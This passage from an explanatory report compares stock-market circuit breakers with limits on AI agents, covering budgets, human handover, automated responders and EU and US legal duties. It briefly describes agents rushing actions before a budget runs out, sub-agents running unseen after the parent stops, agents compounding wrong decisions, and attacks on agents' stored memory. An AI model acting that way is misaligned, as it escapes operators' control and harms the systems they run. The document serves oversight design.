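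The Chinese design resembled the American one that had failed in 1997. In both, a modest fall triggered the first halt, and a slightly larger one closed the market. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the current US design, the market must fall a further 13 percentage points after the first halt before it closes for the day.

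### Whether halts calm markets

A circuit breaker can create a reinforcing loop of its own. Investors who fear that trading is about to stop may sell early, while they still can. Their selling moves the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose a one-point fall in a market normally triggers enough selling to cause a further half-point fall. The loop gain is 0.5, and the total fall settles at two points. If fear of a halt raises the gain to 1.1 near the circuit breaker's threshold, each fall leads to a slightly larger one until the breaker stops trading. The breaker would then have caused the halt by making the last part of the fall unstable.

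Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found this effect in a theoretical model by comparing the same market with and without a breaker. They then looked for it in real trading, using E-mini futures transactions from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the US market was from its next threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the distance shrank, volatility rose, and it rose faster close to the threshold. This pattern fits the model, but news bad enough to bring a market near its threshold could also raise volatility without any breaker.

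Evidence for the other side comes from March 2020, when US trading halted at the first threshold on four days as the Covid pandemic spread. An industry working group examined these halts, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted its conclusions in the SEC filing. Prices were unusually volatile before the halts and settled soon after trading resumed. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

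The group also found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On the other three halt days it kept falling after trading resumed, which suggested to the group that the 7% threshold was not drawing prices toward it. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached.

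Four trading halts in ten days of one crisis are a small sample, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them. The group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and industry advisers, who had helped to run the system they were judging. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market before the March halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them.

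These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the working group's evidence concerns what happened after a trading halt, while Chen and colleagues studied the period leading up to one. A circuit breaker could unsettle the market before a halt and still calm it afterwards.

The evidence from China is more negative. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the two halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed prices from adjusting to news and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that rose to their individual daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the ceilings' pull on prices was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

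Chen recommends setting thresholds well outside a market's ordinary movements, so that routine bad news doesn't trigger them. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Both suggestions apply to AI systems. A low alarm threshold for a noisy measure will stop much legitimate work, and a measure such as "no progress after five attempts" is closer to the problem than total activity.

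The magnet effect is less of a concern for simple programs because they don't anticipate a limit. An agent that can read its remaining budget might anticipate one and rush its last actions. An operator can reduce that risk by requiring approval for irreversible actions, regardless of how much budget remains.

### Where an agent's limits should sit

An operator can get an effective bound, one that covers the whole repeated path, by giving the entire job one budget and having the program around the model enforce it:

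1. Store the remaining calls, time and money outside the agent's history, where neither the agent nor a summary can change them.
2. Before each call, reserve its maximum cost. Count retries, restarts and calls by other agents working on the same job.
3. Refuse the call if too little remains.
4. When the budget runs out, stop every process that the job has started and save its records for a person.

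Reserving the cost of each call before it starts matters when calls run in parallel. Suppose each call costs $3 and the program subtracts the cost only after a call finishes. With $3 left, it could start 50 calls at once, because the balance would still be $3 at every check. The job would then exceed its budget by $147.

The last step is easy to get wrong. An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running unseen after the first agent has stopped. They also point out that if an operator withdraws a permission during a long job, the change has to interrupt agents already working. A program that checks permissions only at the start will let them carry on.

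Markets have the same difficulty with connected systems. In March 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its share-index contracts manually, about a minute after each halt in share trading. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps, even though staff at the exchanges were already on a conference call. An agent that makes four calls a second would make 240 calls in a minute.

The right cap on calls depends on the job. If 99% of successful runs finish within 60 calls, a cap of 100 will interrupt few of them. A narrower limit can stop a loop sooner. With a limit of three attempts per record, the accounting agent would have set the corrupted record aside and gone on to the next. A slow, cheap loop such as Ash and Flux's nine-day exchange needs a time limit.

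Checks that start afresh each round offer less protection than their success rate suggests. If a check misses a harmful action 1% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss reaches 50% after 69 rounds. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of deliberate attacks on agents' stored information. Keeping safety records from one round to the next reduced the attackers' success rate from 88–98% to 0.1%, and the agents still completed 97% of their target tasks when not under attack.

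### When to hand over to a person

A person should decide whether an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting records or sending money. An agent should also hand over to a person when the same failure keeps happening, its instructions conflict or it reaches a limit. Handing over every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent and would probably lead staff to approve requests without reading them.

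The number of staff also limits how quickly people can review cases. Suppose a company's agents hand over 12 cases an hour and the people on duty can examine 10. After eight hours, 16 cases are waiting, and the next one will wait more than an hour and a half. Stopping the agents while they wait for an answer delays the company's work, but letting them continue keeps the loop running until a correction arrives. For risky actions, agents should therefore treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

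The people who respond also need enough information and authority to act. Senior staff at Knight noticed the positions building up, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar decision on 27 June 2026 and let the evaluation continue.

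Operators can decide in advance, in a written rule, when to stop a system. Knight could have had a rule to disconnect its program whenever it sent out orders for far more shares than customers had requested, and to look for the cause afterwards. The rule must also cover restarting. In the good practice FINRA describes for orders that a broker's system holds for review, staff follow listed steps and record why they released an order, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons. A company could do the same when an agent requests a larger budget.

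Practice probably helps people recover from a halt. US shares reopened fastest after the last of the four trading halts in March 2020. The working group partly credited what traders had learned from the first three, though the last halt also came at midday, when every share already had a recent price. A company can rehearse by stopping an agent on purpose and timing how long staff take to work out what it was doing.

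### Automated responders that make an incident worse

Since people are slow to respond to software faults, some engineers want AI agents to respond first. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea. Agents would investigate faults in a company's software, fix what they could and call a person only for problems they couldn't solve. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. To fix faults, though, the agents need permission to change live systems without asking, and each change affects the measurements they act on next.

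Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity, and a responder restarts any server that fails a check or exceeds 90%. One server fails a check by chance, and the responder restarts it. Its work moves to the other nine, which rise to about 94%, so the responder restarts them too and takes the whole service down. Each restart followed the rule, but the original fault would have affected only one server.

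Limiting the responder to one restart at a time, and making it wait until that server is working again, would have prevented the outage. The responder should also stop and call someone if the measurements are worse after its first action. This would guard against the fault that the DevOps engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), where an agent makes one wrong decision and then takes further actions based on it.

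Hochstein mainly worries that people will join such an incident only after the agents have failed. They would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He presents this as a prediction, but Knight's staff did make their own incident worse with a hasty repair, and an automated responder could make many more such repairs in the same 45 minutes. Staff should be able to switch off all the responders in one step, and the responders should record every change somewhere the incident can't affect.

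### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It doesn't prescribe a particular measure, so developers could slow retraining, reweight data or do something else.

Other articles cover high-risk systems whether or not they keep learning. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it safely. It also mentions that people may rely too much on its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a stop button would not be enough if nobody on duty were allowed to use it.

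Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how these interact with other AI systems. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a search for loops between companies. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A loop that slightly raises everyone's prices would probably not count as a serious incident.

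Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed the main deadline for the high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same. High-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws has until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the 2026 changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

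In the US, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, lets a medical device manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of future changes. Changes that stay within the plan don't need new approval. For AI devices, the Food and Drug Administration expects the plan to describe the changes, how they will be tested and their likely risks. This limits how far retraining can change a model, but it might not reveal a feedback loop in which the model's predictions affect treatment. For example, a model that predicts hospital readmissions could pass a test on old records and still fail once doctors acted on its predictions.
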